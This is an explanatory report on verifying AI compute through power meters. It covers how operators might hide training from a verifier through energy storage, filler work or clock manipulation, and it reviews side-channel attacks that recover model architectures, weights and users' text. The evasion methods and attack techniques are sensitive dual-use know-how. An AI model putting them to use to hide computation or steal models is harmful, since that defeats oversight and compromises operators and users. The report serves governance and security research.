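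Energy storage can smooth out the power swings of training without wasting computation. A battery or capacitor charges while the chips communicate and discharges while they compute, so a meter upstream records a nearly flat load. The verifier can still detect the swings by putting a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. But NVIDIA's GB300 racks have built-in storage, so the verifier would have to install its meters inside the racks and would lose much of the convenience of measuring a whole building.

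Moving the meter closer to the chips doesn't help against filler computation, which makes the chips themselves draw steady power. The verifier can still ask why the smoothing is on. If Uptime Institute is right that inference doesn't cause these power swings, a company that only serves users has little reason to pay for smoothing. But its use is weak evidence of training, because the same data centre may be built for both training and inference, and at Meta a single software setting turns the smoothing on.

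## How much hidden computation a power reading leaves possible

Smoothing can remove the pulse of a training run from a power trace, but a meter on the supply still records the total energy used. That total is relevant because a threshold of 10²⁶ operations applies to total computation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues consider an operator who declares an amount of work and a verifier who reads only the total energy the chip used in the same period. They ask how much undeclared work the chip could have done while the reading remained consistent with the declaration.

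Baker and colleagues proposed estimating a chip's operations from its power use and comparing the estimate with the declared work. They warned that there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation, but thought the errors might be small for any given workload. The later paper, which Baker co-wrote, quantifies the uncertainty when the verifier doesn't know what the undeclared work might be.

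The quantity β is the largest amount of hidden computation a power reading can't rule out, as a share of the chip's declared capacity. Declared capacity is the most operations the chip could do in the period the reading covers, using the number format the operator declared, such as 16-bit. If β is 0.5, the chip could have done hidden work equal to up to half that maximum. A second quantity, *h*, is the share of declared capacity that the declared work uses.

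Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator can't forge the meter's reading and that the declared work ran. The second assumption is a large one because a power meter can't confirm it, so the verifier needs another method, such as rerunning parts of the work.

### One limit from energy, another from time

The energy total is the model *P* = *rF* + *P*₀ added up over the period. If the chip did *D* declared operations and *X* hidden ones, it used

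$$E = r_D D + r_X X + E_0,$$

where *r*_D and *r*_X are the average energies per declared and hidden operation, and *E*₀ is the overhead. The verifier reads *E* and knows *D* from the declaration. It knows the other quantities only within ranges.

Suppose a declared operation takes between *r*_lo and *r*_hi, and the overhead lies between *E*_lo and *E*_hi. Honest work could use as much as *r*_hi*D* + *E*_hi, so the verifier can't object to any reading up to that level. But the declared work may have needed only *r*_lo*D* + *E*_lo, and the difference could have gone into hidden work. Dividing the difference by *r*_min, the least energy that a hidden operation can take, gives the most hidden operations that the energy allows:

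$$X \le \frac{(r_{\text{hi}}-r_{\text{lo}})\,D + (E_{\text{hi}}-E_{\text{lo}})}{r_{\text{min}}}.$$

As a share of declared capacity, this limit is a straight line, *sh* + *b*, with

$$s = \frac{r_{\text{hi}}-r_{\text{lo}}}{r_{\text{min}}}, \qquad b = \frac{P_{\text{hi}}-P_{\text{lo}}}{r_{\text{min}}\,F_{\text{max}}}.$$

The slope *s* comes from uncertainty about the declared work, and *b* from uncertainty about the overhead power, which lies between *P*_lo and *P*_hi. *F*_max is the chip's peak rate in the declared format.

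The share of computation that could be hidden does not depend on the length of the measurement period. A longer measurement averages out the meter's random errors, but the error due to uncertainty about energy per operation grows in proportion to the total energy. Taking more recordings therefore does not solve the problem here, though it can often compensate for a weak training detector.

Hidden work also needs time on the machine. The declared work occupies at least a share *h* of the period, which leaves at most 1 − *h*. If the chip can do hidden operations γ times as fast as declared ones, the free time has room for (1 − *h*)γ. Hidden work has to fit within both limits, so

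$$\beta(h) = \min\left[\,sh+b,\;(1-h)\gamma\,\right].$$

The energy limit rises with *h*, because more declared work brings more uncertainty about its energy. The time limit falls, because more declared work leaves less free time. The worst case for the verifier is where the two lines cross:

$$h^* = \frac{\gamma-b}{s+\gamma}, \qquad \beta^* = \gamma\,\frac{s+b}{s+\gamma}.$$

### The A100 example

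Kimpson and colleagues found that multiplying 16-bit matrices on A100s took 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation, depending mostly on the numbers in the matrices. Their readings of overhead power on the A100s, widened by 5% for meter error, ran from 59.8 to 101.0 W, a range of 41.2 W.

To find *r*_min, the researchers ran different amounts of 8-bit integer arithmetic in ten-second windows and plotted the energy against the number of operations. The slope, which measures the energy added by one more operation, was 0.53 picojoules, and they used its lower confidence limit, 0.51. Dividing total energy by total operations would have given a higher figure, because the total includes energy that the chip uses anyway.

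NVIDIA's datasheet gives the A100 a peak of 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers, so γ is 2. The other two constants are

$$s = \frac{2.19-1.10}{0.51} \approx 2.14, \qquad b = \frac{41.2}{0.51\times10^{-12}\times 312\times10^{12}} \approx 0.26.$$

| Share of capacity declared, *h* | Energy limit, *sh* + *b* | Time limit, (1 − *h*)γ | β |
|---|---|---|---|
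| 0 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.60 | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A calculation in joules confirms the worst case of 1.16. In one second at *h* = 0.42, the chip does 131 trillion declared operations. Including overhead, they may take as little as 204 joules or as much as 388. The difference of 184 joules is enough for about 361 trillion hidden operations at 0.51 picojoules each, or 1.16 times the declared capacity of 312 trillion. The time limit allows about the same number, since the chip can do about 362 trillion 8-bit operations in the remaining 0.58 seconds.

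The share can exceed 1 because it is measured against the chip's capacity in the declared 16-bit format. The chip does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so in just over half the period it can do more 8-bit operations than it could do 16-bit operations in the whole period. The higher count also matters legally, because the threshold in Executive Order 14110 counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones.

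An ordinary training run uses about half the chip's peak speed. The formula gives 1.0 at *h* = 0.5, which is close to the worst case. Suppose the company with 30,000 accelerators uses A100s and the verifier has a meter on each one. At β = 1.16, the readings couldn't rule out a total of 10²⁶ hidden operations after about 107 days.

The figure of 1.16 applies only if the verifier has confirmed the declared number format. Across all the formats that Kimpson and colleagues tested, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules, so without that confirmation the energy total would hardly limit hidden work, and only the time limit would remain.

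### Between 0.41 and 1.16

The formula gives an upper bound because it sets the energy of the declared work, the overhead, and the energy of the hidden work to their extremes independently. If no real run can reach all three extremes on the same chip in the same period, the true worst case is lower than 1.16.

Hardware tests set a lower bound on how much computation can be hidden. On a second A100, Kimpson and colleagues showed that the energy check could accept a run with hidden work equal to 0.41 of declared capacity. The declared share in that run was 0.216, for which the formula allows 0.72, well above the 0.41 achieved in the test.

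The time limit also relies on published peak speeds, which software rarely reaches. The researchers' programs reached 247 trillion 16-bit and 308 trillion 8-bit operations a second. At those speeds, γ is only 1.25 and the worst case falls to 0.91. A verifier can't safely use 0.91, though, because more efficient software might come closer to the published peaks.

Even the lower bound allows too much hidden computation for most purposes. Each test lasted ten seconds, but if the same share held for longer, 30,000 A100s could do 10²⁶ hidden operations in about 300 days. So the energy check is weak even under less pessimistic assumptions.

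### Re-running the declared work

The verifier can reduce β by narrowing the range for the declared work. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to do this, although they proposed it for confirming that the work ran. The operator hands over everything needed to repeat part of a job, and a data centre that both sides trust reruns that part. *OVIG* (2026) describes an earlier version called Proof-of-Learning, in which a developer saves intermediate states of a training run so that a verifier can replay selected updates.

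A verifier can't check a training run by replaying the whole run from new random starting weights, because *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two such runs end with different models, both valid. Rerunning a few steps from a saved state should give the same result, apart from rounding. But *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that rounding can differ between types of hardware, and even on the same hardware if it does the operations in a different order. The verifier therefore has to decide how large a difference to accept.

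Rounding should matter much less for energy. The verifier can measure the energy per operation directly by re-running the declared work on its own chip with the same data. This measurement can still be off because the verifier's chip may differ from the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s, and the results agreed to within 2–3%. They assume a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation, which reduces β from 1.16 to 0.34. If the difference were 0.2 picojoules, as it might be between chips from different makers, β would be about 0.54. Even if the chips matched perfectly, β would still be 0.26, because re-running the work doesn't reduce the uncertainty about overhead.

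Re-running also requires access to code, so it loses much of what made power measurements attractive. The trusted data centre could in principle report only whether the work matched, but both sides would have to believe that it leaks nothing else.

### The clock condition

The 0.34 figure holds only if the verifier knows how fast the operator's chip was running, because the chip's voltage rises with its clock speed, which raises the energy per operation. *Joule is FLOP* (2026) uses this relationship to model NVIDIA's B200, which lowers its clock speed and voltage when it reaches its power limit. *Green500* (2026) reports that setting the GPUs' power limit to 450 W reduced a benchmark's energy use by 20% and its performance by only 11%.

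The verifier can't assume that the operator's chip runs at the same clock speed as its own, even if both are the same model. *PRISM* (2025) compared GPUs running the same kind of matrix multiplication in production clusters, and found differences of 500 MHz in clock speed and 140 W in power between A100s.

If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, it has to allow for voltage changing the energy per operation by a factor of up to about 1.5, and β goes back up to about 1. For example, if a declared operation might take from 1.46 to 2.19 picojoules, the formula gives a β of 0.99. The verifier would then learn little more from re-running the work than it had from confirming the number format.

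To let the verifier learn the clock speed, the chip could sign its own clock readings, the data centre could lock its clocks under an agreed policy, or an antenna might pick up the clock's radio emission. No one can deploy any of these methods for verification today. Kimpson's later paper on supply current mentions that the bound tightens sharply once the verifier can re-run the declared work, but not that the verifier must know the clock speed. The verifier also has to know how the declared work used the chip's memory, although memory use changed the energy per operation by only about 4% in the A100 tests.

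### Assumptions about the hidden work

Re-running declared work doesn't show how much energy a hidden operation uses. The 0.51 picojoules in the formula comes from multiplying matrices of zeros, which uses little energy but computes nothing useful. A verifier worried about hidden AI work could reasonably assume that each hidden operation uses more energy than that.

To get a more realistic figure, Kimpson and colleagues ran one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, on real text. They tested two configurations, with most of the arithmetic in 8-bit integers. An extra operation used 2.54 picojoules in one configuration and 3.21 in the other. Using the lower confidence limit for the first figure, 2.53, reduces β from 0.34 to 0.071, because the same spare energy is enough for only a fifth as many operations.

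This step requires the verifier to rule out hidden work that uses less energy per operation than the layer the researchers measured. The researchers acknowledge that testing two configurations of one layer can't rule this out for all useful computation. They also didn't train the layer, so a verifier concerned about hidden training would want to measure that separately.

The overhead range of 41.2 W includes readings from a cold chip with no work loaded. If the chip was working throughout the period, the verifier can exclude those readings, which narrows the range to 31.3 W and reduces β to 0.059. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of what remains. A trusted sensor that measured overhead directly would halve β again, to 0.030.

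Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it. The last column uses β to calculate the shortest time in which readings from a meter on each of 30,000 A100s couldn't rule out 10²⁶ hidden operations.

| What the verifier adds | Condition | Worst-case β | Time for 10²⁶ hidden operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reading and number format | The declared work really ran, in the declared format | 1.16 | 107 days |
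| Re-running the declared work | Clock speed and memory use are known, and the chips differ by no more than 0.05 picojoules per operation | 0.34 | 1 year |
| A restriction on the hidden work | It costs at least as much per operation as the measured Pythia layer | 0.071 | 4.8 years |
| A narrower overhead range | The chip was working throughout | 0.059 | 5.7 years |

The last two rows would help a verifier rule out a run of 10²⁶ operations within a year. The second row is borderline, and even that result depends on a clock measurement that isn't available.

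Another option is to assume that hidden work uses 16-bit numbers. Kimpson and colleagues consider this reasonable for training a frontier model, because they don't regard 8-bit integers as viable for that. The assumption reduces β from 1.16 to 0.66 without re-running, and to 0.23 with re-running. This assumption can't be combined with the Pythia figure, which already uses a different value for the energy of a hidden operation.

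### Measurements from one type of chip

All the measurements come from A100s in one cluster, with one version of NVIDIA's driver. The formula should apply to other chips, but the numbers need to be measured again for each chip model. The energy readings also come from NVIDIA's built-in counter. An external meter would have its own errors and would include power-supply losses and perhaps cooling. These would widen the overhead range and raise β.

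The most important gap is again the clock speed. The cluster's administrators didn't let the researchers set it, and it stayed within about 3% of one speed while they measured the declared work, so the factor of 1.5 is an estimate from typical chip voltages. An operator who controls the clock could have a wider range of energy per operation than the researchers measured, so 1.16 is an upper bound only for the ranges in the experiment. The worst case for an A100 could be higher, but not above 2, because the time limit can't exceed γ.

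The range for declared work also comes from large matrix multiplications, where arithmetic limits the speed. A company that serves users spends much of its time on decode, where memory speed is usually the limit. Kimpson and colleagues expect memory use to have a much larger effect on energy per operation there. The verifier would have to measure decode separately before calculating β for the company's declaration.

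Counting the declared operations is also a problem. During training, chips often repeat calculations to avoid storing the results. The formula requires the number of operations the chip carried out, but the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token leaves out the repeats. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting how many repeats an operator may claim. A strict limit would make training less efficient, and a loose one would leave more room for hidden computation.

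The formula describes a single chip, so the 107-day figure assumes a separate meter on each of the 30,000 chips. This again raises the practical problems of fitting thousands of sensors. With one meter for a whole building, the result would also depend on how the operator spreads the declared work over chips and number formats. Kimpson and colleagues do not calculate that result.

### The amount of work and the kind of work

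A β of 1.16 is compatible with the success of training detectors because β depends only on the energy total, while Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy using only the pattern of the current. A chip that draws a steady 330 W for ten seconds uses 3,300 joules, and so does one that switches between 280 and 380 W every half second. A detector can easily distinguish the two, but neither the energy total nor the detector's label gives the number of operations.

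The two results also measure success differently. A classifier's accuracy is an average over the recordings in a test, whereas β describes the worst case the measured ranges allow. The V100 estimates had median errors of 10–15%, but they depended on knowing what kind of job was running, and a verifier can't assume it knows this about undeclared work.

Which result matters more depends on what the agreement forbids. If it forbids all undeclared training, the verifier mainly needs to recognise the kind of work. If it allows training below a threshold, the verifier also needs to know how much training took place, which the pulse tracker of Kimpson and colleagues can't measure.

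*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong essay, argues that a model's total training operations, even if measured well, reveal too little about whether a developer is following the rules. It calls for evidence about individual workloads instead. The objection is fair for rules about how developers train or test their models, but less so for a rule that only sets a compute threshold.

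The pattern of power draw over time might also tighten the bound on hidden computation. The formula lets the energy per operation and the overhead vary freely from moment to moment, but a real chip can change its power and clock only so fast. Kimpson and colleagues expect that a verifier who modelled those limits could learn more from the full trace than from its total. They have not yet calculated how much this would lower β.

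## What side-channel research has recovered about AI models

A detailed power trace helps a verifier, but it may also contain information that the operator has good reason to keep secret. Security researchers have studied how much a thief could learn about an AI model by measuring the same signals from the machine that runs it. Their experiments are the best available evidence of what an inspector's sensor might reveal.

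*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) sorts the targets of side-channel attacks into a model's architecture, its parameters (mainly the weights) and its inputs. The architecture is the number of layers in the network, what each one does, and the order in which they run. Each layer also has settings, such as its width, called hyperparameters. The inputs are the users' data, such as prompts or medical images.

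A model's architecture is much easier to recover than its weights. A chip works through a network layer by layer, and different kinds of layer use its arithmetic units and memory differently. Its power draw and emissions therefore change from one layer to the next, and a single recording can show much of the architecture. Changing one weight only affects the numbers inside a layer, flipping a few bits among the billions that the chip is switching, so researchers usually need thousands or millions of recordings to isolate its effect.

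The methods for recovering weights come from cryptography, where researchers have used side channels to extract secret keys since the 1990s. But a typical key is only 16 or 32 bytes long, while a model with 100 billion two-byte weights takes up 200 gigabytes. Mohammadi and colleagues add that different layers of the same network can leak very differently, so a method that works on one layer may fail on the next.

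### Architecture

Recovering an architecture can take very little equipment. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, used a $3 magnetic sensor at a GPU's power cable to reconstruct the architectures of 64 networks that were not in their method's training data. The networks included well-known image-recognition designs and had up to 514 steps, each a single operation such as applying a filter to an image.

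To score a reconstruction, the researchers counted the corrections it would need:

$$D = \frac{\text{steps to add, remove or replace}}{\text{steps in the real network}}.$$

Maia and colleagues perfectly recovered the steps of 40 of the 64 networks. Each reconstruction's error score is the number of corrections it needs per step, so a perfect one scores 0, and one missing step in a network of eight gives 1/8, or 0.125. The average over all 64 was 0.118. The 24 imperfect reconstructions must therefore have averaged about 0.31, or nearly one correction for every three steps, which means some of the failures were large.

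The researchers also estimated the settings of 1,804 convolutional layers with 96–97% accuracy. They could not recover the weights, because the signal depended on the kind of operation and very little on the numbers being processed. Seven reconstructed networks, trained from scratch on the same public images as the originals, performed about as well as the originals. A thief with only the architecture would still have to pay for training and find suitable data.

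These results depend on favourable conditions. Maia and colleagues assume an attacker who can submit inputs of a known size, in batches large enough to keep the GPU busy. The attacker also needs recordings from a similar GPU to learn from. In tests on six GPUs, each excluded from the training data when it was the target, accuracy in identifying steps ranged from 61% to 94% and was lowest for the oldest GPU. Accuracy fell below 50% once unrelated programs took up nearly half of the GPU.

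*Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes ModelSpy, a system that needs no access to the computer. It picks up a GPU's radio emissions, which travel much further than the magnetic field around a cable. The researchers tested it on 260 networks it hadn't encountered before, running on five NVIDIA gaming GPUs. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* reported that ModelSpy reconstructed a model's layer structure with up to 97.6% accuracy.

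Xiao and colleagues divided each recording into short moments, and the 97.6% is only the share of moments they labelled with the right type of layer. Long layers therefore count for more than short ones. If one layer takes up 950 of 1,000 moments and nine short layers share the other 50, a method that gets half of those 50 wrong still scores 97.5%, although it may have misidentified four or five of the ten layers.

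The number of corrections per layer is a better guide to whether the architecture is right. ModelSpy averaged 0.14, or about one correction for every seven layers. The rate was 0.20 for ResNet-101, a deep image-recognition network, and 0.093 for variants of BERT, an early language model. ModelSpy also estimated layer settings with 94.0% accuracy overall.

The 97.6% figure also does not hold at a distance of several metres. In tests with one of the five GPUs, the same measure was about 87% at five metres and 42% at seven. Accuracy stayed above 90% through walls of wood, concrete and glass. A busy Wi-Fi router one metre from the computer reduced accuracy by about nine percentage points. Accuracy averaged 70.5% when the system was trained on one generation of GPUs and tested on another.

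Even an imperfectly recovered architecture can help an attacker fool a model, for example into misreading a road sign. The attacker can train a stand-in with the recovered architecture, find inputs that fool it, and try them on the real model. These inputs fooled the real model about 20 percentage points more often with architectures from ModelSpy than with a mixture of common designs.

Only one of these experiments tested a GPU built for data centres, and it used no outside sensor. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) read the power and temperature of an NVIDIA A40 through NVIDIA's own software, about seven times a second, while it ran inference for two minutes. Their assumed attacker was a cloud customer spying on another customer who shares the same GPU. From these readings, they identified which family a model belonged to with 95% accuracy across eight public language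 models and 91% across eight vision models. The largest of the language models had about 3 billion weights.

This task is much easier than ModelSpy's, because the classifier only had to choose among models it already had recordings of. But many companies use models from a small public pool. Adnan Siraj Rakin of Binghamton University wrote in Computer Architecture Today, a blog for hardware researchers, that recovering an architecture is often a matter of recognising which known design someone is running. Such a classifier is less of a threat to a developer with an unpublished design, at least until someone records that design elsewhere.

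*Energon* also suggests that operators who share telemetry may reveal enough for someone to recognise a familiar model. When Chaudhuri and colleagues told NVIDIA about their findings, the company replied that customers should turn telemetry off in security-sensitive settings, whereas a verifier who relies on telemetry would be asking operators to leave it on.

### Layer settings on Google's Edge TPU

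In *TPUXtract* (2025), Kurian, Dubey and colleagues at North Carolina State University report recovering the type and size of every layer in models running on Google's Edge TPU, a chip designed specifically for AI. They also recovered details such as filter sizes and activation functions, and report 99.91% accuracy. Their method worked out each network one layer at a time, so unlike earlier methods, it could handle models it had no previous recordings of.

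NC State's press release, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, says that the technique recreated a stolen model with 99.91% accuracy. The paper is about layer settings, and its list of what the attack extracts doesn't include weights, so the figure doesn't mean that the attack produced an almost perfect copy of the whole model. As with Maia and colleagues' reconstructions, the thief would still have to train the copy.

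The attack also requires close access. The researchers put a probe on the chip while it ran the model, and they needed a second device of the same type for comparison. They reported the vulnerability to Google.

The Edge TPU is a small, low-power chip that runs trained models in devices such as cameras. The TPUs in Google's data centres are far larger, can also train models, and often work together in groups of thousands. None of the studies discussed here measured a data-centre TPU, so it is unknown whether the 99.91% result would hold in a data centre full of them.

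### Weights

To find a weight, researchers calculate how the chip's emissions should vary with the input for each possible value, then compare these predictions with their recordings. The correct value should match best. They repeat this for every weight, so the work grows with the number of weights. On GPUs, researchers have recovered only small parts of small networks. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack, NNLeak, that extracted complete networks from another type of AI chip by analysing its power draw.

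To their knowledge, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, were the first to extract weights from GPUs this way. They attacked the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, two small NVIDIA computers for products such as drones and smart cameras. They assumed an attacker who can open the device, knows the model's architecture and inputs, and has an identical device to practise on.

On the Jetson Nano, researchers recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of an image-recognition network, roughly 0.2% of the network's total of about 5 million. On the Orin Nano, they recovered 316 parameters. Recovering individual weights took up to 20 million recordings on the Jetson Nano, collected over ten days, and 3 million on the Orin Nano, collected in one day. Each weight then took five or six minutes to calculate.

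Weights in later layers can be much harder to recover. In the 8-bit version of the network on the Orin Nano, each measurable result beyond the first layer depends on four weights, which have about 4.3 billion possible combinations, compared with 256 possible values for a single weight. The researchers lacked the computing power to extract a whole model. They believe a well-funded company or government would have enough, but nobody has publicly demonstrated a full extraction on a GPU.

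Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, extended the attack to the tensor cores that AI models mainly use. On an Orin Nano, they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. They needed 100,000 to 300,000 recordings on average, far fewer than some of the earlier weights had taken. They chose the network's inputs so that each result depended on only one unknown weight. This method doesn't work on a language model, which converts each token into a fixed list of numbers before its first layer.

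*Kraken* also describes an exploratory test on a much larger GPU, the RTX 4090 gaming card, running a Llama language model with 1 billion weights. The researchers placed an antenna 100 centimetres away, behind glass. For each of three groups of eight weights, they assumed they already knew seven and tried to identify the eighth from 5,106 possible values. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one group, fifth in another and twelfth in the third.

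Even with seven of the eight weights known, the method correctly identified only one of its three targets. Random guessing would rank the correct value around 2,550th on average, so the emissions do contain some information about the weights. Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting this information from this distance is not yet practical.

The antenna picked up other information much more easily. The recordings showed how many tokens the model had generated, because each token takes a separate pass through the network. Larger batches also made each pass longer. A verifier could use this information to check a declaration about inference without recovering any weights.

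### Inputs and outputs

Users' data can leak as well. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues measured the emissions of an Edge TPU and reconstructed images it was processing, across several network architectures. They are mainly concerned about devices that handle faces, fingerprints or medical scans in places where a stranger can reach the hardware.

Side channels can also reveal text that a model writes on a small device. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) ran a Llama model with 1 billion weights on a Raspberry Pi 5, a credit-card-sized computer with an ordinary processor and no AI accelerator. They used the processor's emissions to identify which of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "depression", the model had just written. They were right 97.2% of the time, while random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

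In that test, too, the system only had to choose from a known list. The researchers went further by reconstructing the model's internal state just before it produced a word and using that to rank all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. For words in the system's training data, the correct token ranked first 94.3% of the time. For other words, it ranked in the top 100 in 67% of cases, but the version of the system that achieved this never ranked it in the top five. These less precise rankings can reveal that a user is talking about an illness, but not which one.

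The paper also reports recovering users' prompts, with the key word correct in 88.7% of cases. But every test prompt asked the model to repeat "hello" and one other word, so only one word was unknown. Recovering a real prompt with hundreds of words would be much harder.

The test conditions were also unusually controlled. The processor ran at a fixed speed and answered one request at a time, and the sensitive word always came second in the answer. The system was trained on more than 1,600 recordings of each word. Alhalawani and colleagues leave GPUs to future work and expect the higher clock speeds and parallel computation of GPUs to make the attack harder.

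### From one device to a data centre

All of these models were small enough to run on a single chip, and most of the chips were gaming GPUs or smaller. Pankner and colleagues describe attacks that need physical access as infeasible in data centres, because outsiders can't get near the hardware. This barrier doesn't apply to an inspector, whose sensors are installed by agreement. The inspector may also be able to record for months and practise on identical chips.

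A model's architecture is the secret most likely to leak. Maia and colleagues needed large batches to get a clear signal, which data centres use anyway. Their cheap sensor also worked in computers with several GPUs if the power cables were more than 7 millimetres apart.

An inspector's sensor might also be fast enough. Gargiulo and Kulp could still classify workloads with about 95% accuracy at 38,000 samples a second, and Maia and colleagues' sensor took 47,000. In a model with 100 layers that completes 20 decode steps a second, each layer lasts about half a millisecond, so the slower rate would give 19 samples per layer. That might be enough to count the layers, since large language models repeat almost the same block many times. Alhalawani and colleagues could make out all 16 blocks of their Llama model, although it ran on a Raspberry Pi and they measured it with much faster equipment.

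No one has tested side-channel recovery of a model's architecture on a large model in a data centre. Operators usually divide such a model among several chips, so each recording would show only part of it, along with pauses while the chips exchange results. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the GPUs, but haven't tried it. In a data hall, an antenna would also pick up thousands of other GPUs with similar emissions, which would probably be harder to filter out than those of a Wi-Fi router. An inspector's sensor on each supply cable would avoid that problem, so it is a more realistic threat to the architecture's secrecy than an antenna in the corridor.

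The weights are much harder to recover, mainly because there are so many of them. The table uses *BarraCUDA*'s rate of six minutes per weight and excludes the time needed to make the recordings.

| Weights to recover | One at a time | 10,000 in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 9,564, as on the Jetson Nano | 40 days | 6 minutes |
| 5 million, a small image-recognition network | 57 years | 2 days |
| 100 billion, a large language model | 1.1 million years | 114 years |

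Only the first row gives a number of weights that researchers have recovered from a GPU. The other rows are extrapolations, and the last probably understates the time a thief would need. *BarraCUDA* tested about 35,000 possible values for each 16-bit weight. *Kraken* estimates up to 2⁴⁴ combinations for a language model, about 500 million times as many. Better methods and faster computers would shorten these times, but they would have to improve enormously to make theft practical.

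Someone who steals a fine-tuned version of a public model has less to recover, because the original weights are already available. *Kraken* points out that low-rank adaptation adds only a small set of new weights, so a thief needs to recover only those. A company that adapts an open model is therefore more exposed than a developer that trains its own from scratch.

An inspector would have little trouble collecting enough recordings. A server that completes 20 decode steps a second passes through its model 20 million times in less than 12 days. The weight attacks also require knowing the inputs, which would be harder because a working server combines requests from many strangers. *BarraCUDA* found that processing 16 inputs at a time instead of one raised the number of recordings needed only from about 300,000 to 500,000, but the attacker knew all 16. *Kraken* still detected traces of the weights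 with a batch of 128, but all 128 inputs were identical.

Larger chips are also harder to attack because more processing blocks work at once. The Orin Nano's GPU has eight, and an H100 has 132. Horvath and colleagues expect that an attacker could cover a data-centre GPU by using more probes, at a higher cost, but they haven't tested one. Rakin concludes that no existing side channel can reliably recover weights at the scale of a large language model. He thinks attackers will have more success recovering coarser facts, such as how many weights are zero or how many bits each weight has, and will then train a copy of the model to fill in the rest.

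A large batch may give inputs some protection, because each reading combines the data of many users. An inspector would have to separate one user's request from perhaps a hundred others, which none of these experiments tried. Scher and Thiergart expected a model to draw power in much the same pattern whatever it is writing about, and Maia and colleagues' results at the power cable support this. But *Kraken*'s antenna detected differences between inputs on the RTX 4090, using 50,000 recordings and 32 copies of the same input in each batch. Scher and Thiergart are therefore probably right about slow sensors on a cable, but not about every instrument an inspector might use.

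## Keeping model secrets safe from the inspector's sensors

A sensor can record information about the model or its users, so an operator that isn't hiding any work can still have a legitimate reason to refuse it, especially if the inspector works for a rival government. Baker and colleagues consider only methods that could keep models, data and code confidential. They warn that verification without enough restraint could expose sensitive information and concentrate power among those who collect it.

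### How much detail each purpose needs

Recognising a workload takes far less detail than recovering weights. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier was still 94.6% accurate after they cut the sampling rate 256-fold, to about 38,000 readings a second. Horvath and colleagues took 20 billion readings a second to recover weights, about 500,000 times as many. Their chip ran at 920 megahertz, so they had about 22 readings per clock cycle. At 38,000 readings a second, a sensor would take one reading every 24,000 cycles of that chip.

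This suggests that the two sides could agree on a sensor too slow to recover weights. But the gap doesn't prove that such a sensor is harmless. One successful experiment used 20 billion readings but didn't need that many, and the attack worked better when the researchers averaged their recordings over three to five clock cycles. A slow sensor can also reveal secrets other than weights. Maia and colleagues reconstructed architectures with a $3 sensor that took only 47,000 readings a second.

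A sensor with a low sampling rate can still pick up fast variations, because without a filter in front of the recorder they show up as false slow ones. Kimpson's recorder had no such filter. During training, the fast variations added at most 0.32% to the signal's variance, but on an idle GPU they could have been up to 13 times as large as the genuine slow signal.

An operator might therefore insist on a physical filter. The simplest consists of a resistor *R* and a capacitor *C*, and it weakens signals above the frequency

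$$f_c = \frac{1}{2\pi RC}.$$

With a 1,000-ohm resistor and an 8-nanofarad capacitor, the cutoff frequency *f*_c is about 20 kilohertz, and an ideal filter would weaken a 1-gigahertz signal about 50,000-fold. Both sides could easily check these two components. But the filter would let through signals below 20 kilohertz, which might reveal the sequence of a model's layers.

### Text from the choice of experts

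Secrets can also leak from information that looks harmless. Many language models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains several smaller networks and sends each token to only a few of them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, has 24 layers and picks 4 of 32 experts in each. *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages from these choices alone. Random errors in the choices reduced accuracy but didn't eliminate the leak.

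Nuriyev and Kulp started with the exact list of choices and didn't try to measure them physically. They think power or electromagnetic measurements could plausibly reveal the choices, because earlier researchers had inferred them from a GPU's performance counters. They tested one model and haven't established how well the method works on long texts.

Even so, the result gives operators reason to worry about stored recordings, because an inspector who keeps the raw data can apply any method discovered years later. Nuriyev and Kulp recommend treating the choice of experts as no less sensitive than the text itself.

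### Pass or fail

Nuclear arms control has a similar problem. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it, but the measurements that would show this could also reveal the warhead's design. One answer is an information barrier, a layer of electronics or software between the detector and the inspector. The instrument measures the secret properties, but the inspector sees only whether the object passed or failed.

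In *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, Yan and Glaser describe a demonstration at Los Alamos in August 2000. American experts showed a Russian delegation a system that confirmed six properties of plutonium on a yes/no display.

An attribute system checks whether an object has properties that a warhead should have. A Russian system, AVNG, tested for three: whether plutonium was present, whether there was more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1. A template system instead compares the object's radiation with a recording from a reference warhead, so it can test whether the two objects match without a definition of a warhead. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) says that one such system, TRIS, reduces the radiation measurement to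 16 numbers.

Yan and Glaser report that experts generally consider templates harder to cheat and better suited to inspecting many objects of the same type. Attributes suit a mixture of types and don't require the two sides to store a secret recording between inspections.

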